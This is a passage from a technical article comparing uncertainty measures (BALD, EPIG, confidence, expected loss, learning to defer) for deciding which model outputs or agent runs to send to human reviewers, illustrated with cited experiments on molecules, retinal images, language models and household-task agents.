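They demonstrated the effect on QM9, a collection of about 134,000 small molecules. The model predicted whether an electronic property of each molecule was above or below the median. After the system had used either least confidence or BALD to obtain labels for 30% of the molecules, its accuracy on the others was close to 100%. Accuracy on a separate test set levelled off at about the same value for every selection method, including random selection, so most of the gain came from removing difficult molecules. To check this, the researchers trained five models and identified 4,944 molecules that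 at least four models got wrong. Least confidence and BALD picked out these molecules much faster than the other methods did.

The savings were smaller on biological data. In the company's own collection of 102,855 compounds, the task was to predict whether each compound affected cells the same way as switching off a particular gene. The system reached its target of 98% accuracy only after testing about 80% of the compounds. The model then needed to be right on 90% of the remaining fifth, because 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. On RxRx3, a public data set with 1,674 compounds, selecting by confidence was only slightly better than selecting at random.

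The method also includes a rule for when to stop testing. The model predicts the results of each batch before the laboratory tests it. Since each batch contains the compounds on which the model is least confident, its accuracy there should be no higher than on the rest. If it gets 980 out of 1,000 right, a standard statistical bound puts its accuracy on the untested compounds at 96.7% or more, with 95% confidence. A review team could use its daily checks in the same way to estimate the minimum accuracy of the answers it hasn't read. The rule works only if accuracy rises with confidence, which was true in the drug experiments but won't be if a model makes enough confident errors.

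A live service has less to gain from removing hard cases. Suppose 1,000 of the day's 10,000 answers are wrong. The team's 200 checks can correct at most 200 of them, which would raise overall accuracy from 90% to 92%. Random checks would correct about 20. A perfect ranking is worth having, but it can't come close to the results on QM9 when the team checks only 2% of the answers.

Inference set design also conflicts with the argument that routers should avoid ambiguous cases. In one experiment, the researchers shuffled the labels of all images of the digits 6, 8 and 9, making them unpredictable. Least confidence selected mostly these images in its first 20 batches, and overall accuracy rose because the experiment counted every acquired label as correct. BALD is designed to avoid such cases. Whether that is wise depends on whether a human's answer resolves the case, as a laboratory measurement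 might but a reviewer's guess about question A would not. Neporozhnii and colleagues acknowledge that perfect labels are a strong assumption, and reviewers also make errors.

### Outliers and EPIG

BALD measures information about all of a model's parameters, including those that matter only for questions nobody asks. Houlsby and colleagues accepted this because developers may not know in advance which inputs their model will face, but it means BALD can favour obscure inputs.

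*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal, 2021) illustrates this with a Gaussian process, a model that becomes more uncertain as inputs get further from its training data. BALD scores rose with that distance and were highest infinitely far away. A larger pool of unlabelled examples can therefore make training worse, because it contains more extreme examples for BALD to select. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect on a simple two-class problem. The accuracy of the model trained with BALD fell as the pool grew, and with 100,000 unlabelled points BALD did far worse than random selection.

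Their remedy is the expected predictive information gain (EPIG), which measures how much a label would reduce uncertainty about the inputs that the model will actually face. The developers specify a distribution of target inputs, such as users' questions. If *x* is the input they might label, *y* its unknown label and *x*\* a random target input, then

EPIG(*x*) = average over *x*\* and *y* of [entropy of the prediction for *x*\* − entropy of that prediction after learning that *x* has label *y*].

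Suppose one in ten of users' questions is on the same unfamiliar subject as B and divides the four versions the same way. The other nine resemble C, on which the versions agree. A label for B would reduce uncertainty by an average of 0.55 bits on questions about the unfamiliar subject and by nothing on the rest. EPIG for B is therefore 0.1 × 0.55, or about 0.055 bits. If only one question in a hundred were on that subject, EPIG would fall to about 0.005. BALD would be 0.71 in both cases.

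Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth (2024) prove in *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* that EPIG can never exceed BALD. They describe EPIG as a filtered version of BALD that keeps only the information relevant to the predictions of interest.

This filtering improves training. In the 2023 experiments, EPIG matched or beat BALD on three standard classification problems, each with two kinds of model. It also beat BALD on three versions of a handwritten-digit task. The gap was widest when the model only had to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits. EPIG kept most of its advantage there even when the researchers treated the whole pool as the target. The 2024 experiments used networks that had already learned general features from unlabelled images. EPIG reliably beat random selection, including on ImageNet photographs, but BALD did not. On handwritten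 digits, BALD clearly beat random selection with only two of four network designs.

However, the filter may remove the signal a router needs. Different versions of the model might give confident, contradictory answers to the garbled question about a bus timetable that no longer exists, which would produce a high BALD score. But a label would help with hardly any other question, so EPIG, though the better training criterion, would be close to zero, and the router would not send the answer to an overseer.

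Kirsch and colleagues describe the same behaviour in JEPIG, a variant of EPIG that considers many target inputs together. For outliers unlike the test data, the JEPIG score tends to zero, while the BALD score does not. They mixed images of digits with images of clothing and trained networks to recognise one or the other. In all but one comparison, JEPIG selected fewer irrelevant images than BALD. That helps when choosing training data to label, but a person supervising a digit reader would probably want to know that it had received a picture of a shoe.

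These experiments measured accuracy after training, so they do not directly show that BALD catches more errors than EPIG. The outlier argument also weakens the case for a single score. A team that uses BALD for both jobs can flag unfamiliar inputs but may train its model less efficiently. Using EPIG for training and BALD for review could avoid that problem, but it requires two scores. Still, BALD sometimes works well for training. In the 2024 experiments, it produced large gains over random selection with pretrained networks and pools full of irrelevant images.

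### An early test on medical images

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) ran an early large-scale test of Bayesian uncertainty as a basis for referral in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*. They trained networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. They sampled many predictions for each image with dropout and used the spread of those predictions as the uncertainty score. Like BALD, this spread is zero when all the sampled predictions agree.

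The main test set contained 53,576 photographs from a Kaggle competition. When the researchers set aside the 20% with the highest uncertainty, accuracy rose from about 87% on the full set to about 90% on the rest. They also tested the networks on Messidor, a separate collection of 1,200 photographs. The table below gives the networks' AUROC for telling diseased images from healthy ones, among the images the researchers kept.

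| Photographs | What counted as diseased | None referred | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Any retinopathy | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Kaggle | More than mild | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Messidor | Any retinopathy | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor | More than mild | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

The gains are consistent, but entropy of the averaged prediction worked about as well as the spread, so they do not show that separating ignorance from ambiguity helped. Entropy from a single ordinary run of the network was much less useful. In detecting any retinopathy on the Kaggle images, it did worse than random referral until about 30% of the images had gone to a specialist. Averaging over many versions of the model seems to have mattered more than the choice between entropy and spread.

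Referring images by spread sent unclear cases to specialists. At one cutoff, nearly 20% of the referred images came from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye, compared with about 8% of the images the network kept. Leibig and colleagues considered this a success, because a doctor would want to examine such patients further. They also suggested adding difficult cases to the model's training data, which is the double use the one-score view recommends. But no doctors took part in the referral experiment, which measured only the network's performance on the images it kept.

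*Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, a later paper on the same disease, points out that dropout and similar methods do not guarantee how often their stated uncertainty will include the true grade. Conformal prediction provides that guarantee by giving a set of possible grades instead of a single one.

Leibig and colleagues also tested whether their score could detect unfamiliar inputs, and the result counts against the outlier argument. They gave the networks 49,101 ImageNet photographs, none of which showed a retina. Uncertainty was higher on average than for retinal images, but the scores overlapped too much with those of the Kaggle photographs to separate the two groups reliably. In a classifier like this one, uncertainty is high for inputs that fall on the healthy side of some plausible boundaries and the diseased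 side of others. A photograph of a dog can be far from all the training data and still fall on the same side of every boundary, so the sampled versions of the network agree and BALD is low as well. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs and does so poorly on unusual ones, worked better. Trained on the disease network's internal features, it gave the ImageNet photographs clearly higher scores than the retinal images.

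## The case for ranking outputs by their chance of being wrong

BALD ranks question B, the unfamiliar one, far above question A, the ambiguous one, even though the model gives its answer to each a 50% chance of being wrong. If an uncorrected error costs the company $100, leaving either answer unchecked has an expected cost of $50. A mistake caused by ambiguity is no less harmful to the person who asked than one caused by the model's ignorance. On this view, a router should estimate the expected loss from each answer, whatever the source of the uncertainty.

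### What BALD subtracts

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* divides a model's expected loss into two parts. The Bayes risk is the loss that would remain if the model knew the true probabilities. The excess risk is the additional loss from not knowing them.

Suppose yes is the right answer for 70% of the people who send an ambiguous question, and no is right for the other 30%. A model that answers yes is wrong 30% of the time, all of it Bayes risk, while a model that answers no is wrong 70% of the time, with 30 points of Bayes risk and 40 of excess risk. A router that counted only excess risk would give the yes answer a score of zero and would not send it to a human. At $100 an error, that answer has an expected cost of $30, six times the price of a $5 check.

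Sometimes either answer to an ambiguous question would satisfy the user. In that case the chance of an error is low, and a good estimate of it will be low too. Subtracting the ambiguity from every score would also hide the cases in which the user wanted one particular answer. (Language models' own scores are poor at telling these cases apart, as Staliūnaitė and colleagues found.)

### Deriving the score from the loss

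*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* gives this argument a general form. It measures uncertainty by the expected loss of the best available answer:

uncertainty = the lowest value, over all answers *a*, of Σ *p*(*z*) × loss(*a*, *z*),

where *z* stands for the possible truths and loss(*a*, *z*) is how bad answer *a* would be if *z* were true. Different losses produce different measures. If the answer is a number and the loss is the squared error, the best answer is the mean and the uncertainty is the variance. If the answer is a full set of probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth, the uncertainty is entropy. Entropy therefore suits a forecaster who publishes probabilities.

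The question-answering team gives each user one answer, which is either right or wrong. Its loss is 0 if *a* = *z* and 1 otherwise, so

expected loss of answer *a* = Σ *p*(*z*) over every *z* except *a* = 1 − *p*(*a*).

The chance of being wrong is lowest for the most probable answer, and the uncertainty score is one minus that answer's probability. Averaging the four versions' predictions gives scores of 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.05 for C. Disagreement between versions still matters, because it pulls the average for B towards 50%. A team with only one version would give B a score of 0.05 and probably miss it.

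When some errors cost more than others, the router needs to rank outputs by expected loss, not by the chance of error alone. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and a wrong yes would cost $1,000. If the model answers yes with 92% confidence, the expected loss is 0.08 × $1,000 = $80. That answer should go to a reviewer before A or B, even though the model is much more confident in it.

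Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, study how to estimate this expected loss for each input, so that a system can defer when the estimate exceeds a threshold. They compared two methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One trains a network to predict the loss directly. The other estimates the probability of each class and calculates the expected loss from those probabilities. For a weak classifier with an average loss of 1.30, the best direct prediction was off from the actual loss by 1.09 on average. Using probabilities from a stronger network reduced that error to 0.28, although a standard rescaling of the probabilities raised it to 1.71. The result suggests that the probabilities need not come from the model under review, since a stronger model may assign a low probability to an answer that the weaker one gives confidently.

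Vasilyev and colleagues also recommend labelling the inputs with the highest expected loss, which would be another way to use one score for both jobs. But labels would then go to inputs like the garbled bus-timetable question.

### Why BALD can be far off and still choose good labels

As *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* points out, BALD only estimates how much uncertainty more data would remove. The true value of that quantity is

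entropy of the current prediction − entropy of the prediction after unlimited further data.

Nobody has unlimited data, so BALD relies on the current versions of the model to stand in for what the data would show.

In the example of the coin that may be unfair, suppose an observer considers every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally plausible. Before the first toss, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and the individual predictions have an average entropy of 0.72 bits, so BALD is 0.28 bits. This is wrong if the coin is fair, because no number of tosses will reduce the observer's uncertainty about the next one. It is also wrong if the coin has heads on both sides, because enough tosses will remove the whole bit of uncertainty.

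The researchers measured this error in simple models where they could calculate it exactly. It was large when the models had seen little data and shrank as they saw more. Earlier experiments with small training sets even suggest that it would have been more accurate to assume that further data would remove all the uncertainty, which would make the removable uncertainty equal to the entropy. Yet in the researchers' active-learning experiments, selecting training data with BALD worked better than selecting it by entropy, the opposite of what one would expect under that assumption.

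The researchers' explanation is that active learning looks only a short way ahead. BALD also estimates how much the next label will reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, and in the simple models it tracked this short-run gain more closely than the long-run gain. A developer choosing the next few labels needs only the short-run gain. The researchers do not claim this holds in every setting, but it is consistent with the example of question A, which entropy would select for labelling even though no label could show which version of the model is right.

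A router doesn't have to predict what the model will learn next, so BALD's success at choosing labels is no reason to route with it. But confidence is also an estimate. One minus the highest probability is the expected loss if the model's probabilities are right, and they may not be. The researchers warn that uncertainty alone doesn't reliably show whether to trust a model, and that developers have to compare its predictions with outside evidence.

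### Tests on image classifiers

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) made that comparison on a large scale in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. The simplest score they tested was the highest softmax probability from one run of the classifier. They compared it with entropy, several scores computed from 50 dropout runs, three methods that learn a confidence score during training, and methods for recognising unfamiliar inputs. One of the dropout scores, which they call mutual information, is BALD.

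The study used six image collections, including wildlife photographs, tissue slides and house numbers. Some test images resembled the training images. Others came from sub-classes missing from the training set, such as a kind of ape, or had one of 15 types of corruption at one of five levels of severity. The last group showed classes the network had never learned, so every prediction was wrong.

Their main metric was the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among the answers kept, averaged over all possible cutoffs. Lower is better. For the ten answers used earlier to illustrate that curve, the area is about 0.19. Unlike AUROC, this metric also improves when the classifier makes fewer errors overall. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a learned score called ConfidNet had an AUROC of 0.889, and the highest softmax probability averaged over dropout runs had 0.875. But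 averaging also raised the classifier's accuracy from 73.3% to 75.5%, and the averaged score had the lower area under the risk-coverage curve.

No method beat the softmax scores on every test. Either the single-run score or the dropout average was best or close to best on all tests except those with new classes. The table gives the area under the curve, multiplied by 1,000, for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100.

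| Test images | Highest softmax probability, one run | Highest softmax probability, dropout average | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training images | 70.2 | 67.0 | 76.9 |
| Unseen sub-classes | 230 | 217 | 221 |
| Corrupted | 289 | 269 | 282 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 312 | 311 | 313 |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 321 | 318 | 302 |
| House numbers | 533 | 546 | 535 |

With convolutional networks, BALD did worse than the dropout average in all twelve comparisons that did not involve new classes. With a vision transformer, a newer kind of network, the two performed almost equally.

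BALD should have been most useful on new classes, because the network had not been trained on them. It did have an advantage on TinyImageNet. On wildlife photographs of unseen species, however, the average entropy of the individual dropout predictions, which is the aleatoric part that BALD subtracts, was a better guide to errors. It scored 175 and BALD scored 218, where lower is better. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that they could not use the scores' performance to distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

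The benchmark also complicates Leibig and colleagues' finding that averaging over many versions of a model matters more than the choice of score. On shifted tissue slides, the vision transformer did far better with a single run than with dropout, which cut accuracy from 83% to 61% and raised the area under the curve (lower is better) from 62.5 to 304.

Even the simple score is sensitive to numerical precision. A very confident network can produce probabilities so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1, and those outputs can then no longer be ranked against each other. On CIFAR-10, the vision transformer's AUROC was 0.86 with ordinary 32-bit numbers and 0.95 with 64-bit numbers.

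*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) helps explain why BALD and confidence often perform alike. The researchers split the uncertainty of twelve methods into aleatoric and epistemic parts, using BALD as the epistemic part. On ImageNet, the two parts ranked images in much the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for every method. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also scarcer in the training data, but the researchers estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. In practice, BALD therefore sets ambiguous cases aside less cleanly than it does on question A. A team that routes by BALD may lose less than that example suggests, though it also has less to gain.

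Most of the methods came within 0.014 AUROC of an ordinary network at predicting errors. Mucsányi and colleagues used whichever of up to fourteen scores worked best for each method, so the result does not test BALD alone, but it does show that elaborate methods add little on this task. The method that best recognised corrupted images, which measures how far an image lies from the training data, could not separate right from wrong answers on normal images. A team that wants to catch errors should therefore not choose a score based on how well it recognises unfamiliar inputs.

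### Confidence in a language model's answers

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, adapts entropy to language models by measuring it over meanings instead of exact wordings. An engineer samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, adds up the probabilities in each group and computes the entropy over the groups.

Suppose a model asked for Marie Curie's country of birth answers "Poland" (40%), "She was born in Poland" (30%), "Poland, in the city of Warsaw" (20%) or "France" (10%). The entropy over the four strings is 1.85 bits. The first three answers name the same country, and grouping them leaves a 90/10 split with a semantic entropy of 0.47 bits. Semantic entropy excludes uncertainty about wording but still counts uncertainty from ambiguity, so question A would still score 1 bit.

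Another option, known as P(True), is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and read off the probability that the model gives to the word "True". One minus this probability is a direct estimate of the chance of error. P(True) applies to a particular answer, whereas semantic entropy applies to the question. If the model happens to answer "France", the semantic entropy is still a fairly low 0.47 bits, but P(True) may fall. The weakness of this method is that the model may repeat its misconceptions when it evaluates its answer.

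*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* reports AUROC values for both methods on two models from 2024. LARS, the third score in the table, comes from a separate network trained on labelled answers. The network takes as input the question, the words of the answer and their probabilities.

| Task | Model | Semantic entropy | P(True) | LARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
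| Trivia | Llama 3 8B | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Trivia | GPT-4o-mini | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| School mathematics | Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| School mathematics | GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Biographies | Llama 3 8B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Biographies | GPT-4o-mini | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Training a score on labelled mistakes helped with short answers, which supports the view that a router should predict errors directly. The advantage disappeared on biographies, where one text contains many separate facts.

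### A confidence threshold with a guarantee

Even with a good ranking, overseers don't know how many errors will get through. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) set a confidence threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. Their system uses language models as judges to predict which of two texts, such as chatbot replies, people would prefer. The user chooses the required rate of agreement with humans, say 90%, and an acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, say 10%.

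1. Collect a few hundred comparisons that humans have already judged.
2. Start with a very strict confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the model disagrees with the humans on the cases above it.
3. Compute an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, allowing for the small number of cases.
4. Lower the threshold step by step for as long as this limit stays at or below 10%.

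If 100 cases lie above a threshold and the model gets 4 of them wrong, the upper limit on the error rate is about 7.8%, and the threshold can go lower. If the next threshold admits 200 cases with 16 errors, the observed rate is only 8%, but the upper limit is about 11%, so the procedure stops and keeps the previous threshold.

The guarantee holds however poor the confidence score is, as long as disagreement tends to rise as the threshold falls. A poor score leaves fewer cases above the threshold. To get a better score, Jung and colleagues prompted the judge up to five times, each time with a different set of example judgements, and averaged the probabilities. With GPT-4 judging chatbot replies, this raised the AUROC from 0.64 for the model's ordinary probability to 0.72. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number gave only 0.55.

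The system tries a cheap model first and passes the case to a stronger one if the first model's confidence is too low. If the strongest model is not confident enough either, the system gives no judgement. The researchers tested it on real conversations with chatbots, with a target of 85% agreement and 1,000 random splits of the data. It judged 63% of the cases and met the target in 91% of the runs, using GPT-4 for fewer than a fifth of its judgements. GPT-4 never met the target when it judged every case on its own. When the researchers took GPT-4's stated probabilities at face value and kept only the judgements above 85%, they met the target in 0.1% of the runs.

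Setting the threshold with a human-judged sample provides the outside evidence that a confidence score needs. Confident errors in the sample raise the measured rate of disagreement, so the threshold accounts for them. The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the sample. When the researchers set the threshold on some chatbots' replies and tested it on others', the system still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, but it judged slightly fewer cases.

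The procedure fixes the error rate but lets the number of deferred cases vary, so it could defer more answers than the question-answering team can review. If the system withheld 37% of the answers, as it did in the chatbot test, 3,700 answers a day would need a reviewer, and the team can check only 200.

The researchers' system passes cases to stronger models rather than to people, but they also measured how often people agreed on the cases it declined to judge. When several people compared the same two replies, an average of 82% chose the more popular one in the declined cases, compared with 90% in the others. People were therefore more likely to disagree on the cases where the system had low confidence.

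## The case for deferring where a reviewer would help

Jung and colleagues' results suggest that questions that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. A router that ranks answers by their chance of error may therefore take up most of the reviewers' time with questions they can't answer either. On the third view, no measure of the model alone can determine which answers to defer, because a review helps only if the reviewer does better than the model.

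### Chow's rule with a fallible reviewer

The earlier version of Chow's rule assumed that the reviewer is always right. As before, *p* is the chance that the model's answer is wrong. If the answer still has a chance *q* of being wrong after a review, deferring it has an expected cost of $5 + *q* × $100 instead of $5. Deferral is then the cheaper option when

*p* × $100 > $5 + *q* × $100, that is, when *p* − *q* > 5%.

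Suppose each error costs $100 and a review costs $5. A user asks about an obscure tax exemption. The model has a 30% chance of error and the reviewer, who is not a tax lawyer, has a 28% chance, so a review reduces the expected loss by only $2. Another user asks about a refund policy that the reviewer can look up. The model has a 12% chance of error and the reviewer 2%, so a review reduces the expected loss by $10. The team should defer the refund question but not the tax question, although the model is much less certain about tax. If both are yes-or-no questions, the tax question has an entropy of 0.88 bits and the refund question 0.53, so a router that used entropy would choose the tax question instead.

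The rule also favors reviewing question B, the unfamiliar one, over question A, the ambiguous one, but for a different reason. The model has a 50% chance of error on each. If a reviewer can look up B and gets such questions wrong 4% of the time, a review saves $46. If the reviewer can only guess which reading of A the user intended, a review saves nothing. BALD also ranks B above A, but only by coincidence. If the user's account history makes the intended reading obvious to a reviewer, reviewing A is worth as much as reviewing B, but A's BALD score is still zero.

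If reviewers were equally accurate on every question, subtracting *q* would not change the ranking, and the model's chance of error would be enough to decide which outputs to send them. The argument therefore depends on how much reviewers' accuracy varies. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, report that people labelling small photographs correctly identified 91% of the cats and 97.8% of the horses. At $100 an error, that difference is worth $6.80 a picture, more than the price of a review.

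A reviewer's error rate combines wrong answers that the reviewer fails to correct and right answers that the reviewer spoils. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, separate the two. If an intervention rescues a share *r* of the cases that would have failed and ruins a share *d* of those that would have succeeded, then

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*.

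On the tax question, a reviewer who corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 10% of right ones wrong would produce the figures above, because 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.02.

Vasudev and colleagues tested this on agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. A second model, the critic, predicted which runs would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it expected a failure, it either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. One agent's success rate on a question-answering task fell from 64% to 38%, while another's hardly changed. Interventions helped on simulated household tasks, where one agent failed 89% of the time in a pilot. They turned about 12% of its failing runs into successes and 56% of its successful runs into failures, so they could raise its success rate only if it failed more than about 82% of the time without them, or 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56).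 On the full set of tasks, warnings raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points. A human who takes over a case would probably do less damage than an automatic warning, but the experiment shows that intervening can make results worse even when failures are predicted accurately.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, notes that a predictor can achieve a high AUROC just by recognising difficult issues. A retry may not help if the agent cannot solve the issue. The paper recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

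### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a way of training a router on a record of what the reviewer got right and wrong. In Mozannar and Sontag's version, *h*(*x*) is the model's answer to input *x*, *m* is the reviewer's answer and *y* is the right one. The router, which they call a rejector, sets *r*(*x*) = 1 to defer and *r*(*x*) = 0 to let the model answer. Training aims to minimise the average of

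[*h*(*x*) ≠ *y* and *r*(*x*) = 0] + [*m* ≠ *y* and *r*(*x*) = 1],

where each bracket counts as 1 if its contents are true and 0 otherwise. This joint loss counts the mistakes of whoever handles the case. Amin and colleagues' objective, by contrast, ignored errors on the cases that humans handled.

Ideally, the model gives its most probable answer unless the reviewer is at least as likely to be right. Adding a charge of 0.05 per review ($5 as a share of $100) gives the five-point rule above. If the reviewer is perfect, that rule becomes the original form of Chow's rule.

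Gradient descent can't minimise the joint loss directly, because the loss changes in jumps. Mozannar and Sontag therefore give the network's softmax one extra output, "defer", alongside the possible answers. Training minimises

−log(probability of the right answer) − [*m* = *y*] × log(probability of "defer").

The second term counts only when the reviewer was right, so training raises the "defer" output on the kinds of input the reviewer handles well. A network flexible enough to minimise this loss exactly would provably follow the ideal rule. On the refund question, the model is right 88% of the time and the reviewer 98%. Such a network would assign 0.88 / 1.98 = 0.44 to the model's answer and 0.98 / 1.98 = 0.49 to "defer", so the question would go to the reviewer.

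Training the model and router together also lets a small model specialise. Suppose the reviewer is excellent on one of two groups of cases and the model is too simple to fit both. A model trained alone compromises and does poorly on each group, while a jointly trained one can concentrate on the group the reviewer finds hard. In 200 simulated data sets of this kind, joint training beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average. To get that result, the researchers had to exclude the cases the reviewer got right from the model's training data.

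On photographs with real human labels, joint training reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 95.1% for the separate approach, but it sent 48% of the images to humans instead of about 21%. A team that can check only 2% of its answers would have to rank them by the expected benefit of review and check those ranked highest.

Each training example for learning to defer needs the input, the right answer and the reviewer's answer. A team that usually treats its reviewers' answers as correct can't use those records alone, because the reviewers would appear never to make mistakes. It needs a second source for the right answer, such as a specialist or a later test result. In the photograph experiment, Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for only 5,000 training images. They trained a network on those to predict human mistakes and used its predictions for another 50,000 images.

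*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) shows that training the classifier and router together matters less for large models. For yes-or-no tasks, the paper proves an upper limit on the worst-case advantage of joint training, and this limit falls as the classifier becomes more flexible relative to the router. When few examples had human answers, training the classifier first and the router afterwards worked better. This suggests that a team with a large language model could leave the model unchanged and train only a router.

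### Active learning about the reviewer

Charusaie and colleagues also use active learning to reduce the number of human answers needed. Their algorithm, Disagreement on Disagreements, works like query by committee, except that the committee makes predictions about the reviewer.

1. Start with a set of candidate rules, each of which predicts the inputs on which the reviewer will be wrong.
2. Find inputs on which the remaining candidates disagree, and ask the reviewer to answer some of them.
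3. Discard every candidate that failed to predict whether the reviewer would be right.
4. After several rounds, use a surviving candidate to predict the reviewer's mistakes on a larger set of examples.
5. Train the model and router on those examples.

The number of human answers needed to reach an error of ε grows in proportion to log(1/ε) / ε² with randomly chosen questions, but roughly in proportion to log(1/ε) with this algorithm. Cutting the error from 10% to 1% would therefore take 200 times as many answers with random questions and about twice as many with the algorithm. The proof assumes that one of the candidates predicts the reviewer's mistakes perfectly and that some combination of model and router makes no errors. Neither assumption will hold exactly for people who answer the same question differently on different days.

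The researchers tested the algorithm on artificial data in which each input was a number between 0 and 1. Above 0.3, the right answer was always the same, and the human always got it wrong. Below 0.3, the right answer was a coin toss that the model could not predict but the human always knew. The algorithm needed fewer human answers than the alternatives to reach a similar error.

The example is also a problem for the first view. Once a model has learned these data, all its plausible versions will give the inputs below 0.3 a probability of 50%, so their BALD scores will be zero. Yet those are the inputs the human should handle. Someone with information the model lacks may easily resolve uncertainty that is irreducible for the model.

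### Measuring the value of an intervention

An agent's work can be reviewed at any point in a run, and whether the review helps depends on what has already happened. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) defines the intervention value at a given point as the expected utility of handing over there, and the advantage of intervening as that value minus the expected utility of letting the agent continue.

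They measured both in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. A success scored 1 and a failure −1, with 0.05 subtracted for a handoff and 0.01 for each step. The controller, the program that routes each case, could also quit for a utility of 0. Suppose two runs each have an 82% risk of failure. In one, an expert would finish the task in five steps, so handing over has a utility of 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.90. In the other, the agent has done something irreversible and the expert would fail too. The controller should hand over the first run and quit the second, but it can't tell them apart using a failure score alone.

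Ordinary records show only what happened after the action taken. To find out what would have happened otherwise, Zhang and colleagues used prefix branching. They replayed a recorded run to a chosen point and checked that every step matched the original. From there, they let the agent continue in one copy and handed over to an expert in another. They trained a controller on the utilities of these branches, with quitting assigned a utility of 0. Once deployed, the controller makes one choice based only on the run so far, without trying the alternatives.

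The main experiment changed only what the controller learned to predict. Every version used the same 26 features of the run, the same type of prediction model and, except in the last row of the table, the same way of setting thresholds. Regret is the average difference in utility between the best branch and the one the controller chose.

| What the controller learned to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
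| Whether the agent would fail | 0.513 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 |
| Whether the expert would succeed | 0.124 |
| Advantage of the expert over continuing | 0.152 |
| Utility of handing over to the expert | 0.094 |
| Utilities of continuing and of handing over | 0.069 |

Changing the training target from the agent's failure to the utility of a handoff cut regret from 0.51 to 0.09. Training on the expert's advantage over the agent did slightly worse than training on the handoff's utility because the controller had three options, including quitting. A small advantage may mean that both would succeed or that both would fail, and the controller should quit only if both would fail. In a second set of runs, with decisions spread over the course of each task, regret fell similarly, from 0.295 to 0.098.

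Recalibration, which adjusts scores until a stated 70% risk means failure 70% of the time, could not have produced this improvement. A strictly increasing adjustment leaves the cases in the same order, so any threshold on the new scores selects the same cases as some threshold on the old ones. Among cases with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best for 46% and quitting for 48%, and the two kinds were mixed together along the scale. Zhang and colleagues also recalibrated the agent's stated confidence, which cut its average calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006. Regret stayed at 0.318. (Recalibration can still help a team that fixes its threshold in advance, as Chow's rule does at 5%.)

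They then tested the controllers on 300 new tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 taking over when a controller handed off.

| Policy | Tasks handed off | Tasks completed | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 0% | 24% | −0.72 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40% | −0.39 |
| Hand off when failure is likely | 48% | 37% | −0.15 |
| Compare the predicted results of each action | 35% | 45% | 0.02 |
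| Quit at the first decision | 0% | 0% | −0.01 |

The action-comparing controller handed off less often than the failure-based one (35% against 48%) and completed more tasks (45% against 37%). It also completed more tasks than the policy of always handing off. However, its utility was only 0.03 higher than that of quitting immediately, and the two controllers differed in more than their training target. The researchers also could not determine how much of the gain came from choosing better handoffs and how much from better decisions about when to stop.

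In the main experiment, the expert was a planning program built into the simulation, and in the 300-task test it was a stronger model, so none of these handoffs went to a person. A human reviewer costs more and needs time to understand what the agent has done. One variation suggests these differences could matter. When the planner took only two or three steps and then stopped, controllers trained on a single measure of the handoff did worse on average than those trained on failure. Only the version that predicted the utilities of both continuing and handing over still did better.

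The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, where the intervention was to have the same model check its own answer. That check rarely helps, so a router can't gain much by choosing when to use it. Regret fell from 0.423 to 0.394 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 0.436 to 0.417 on HotpotQA, which requires facts from several documents. The HotpotQA difference could be due to chance.

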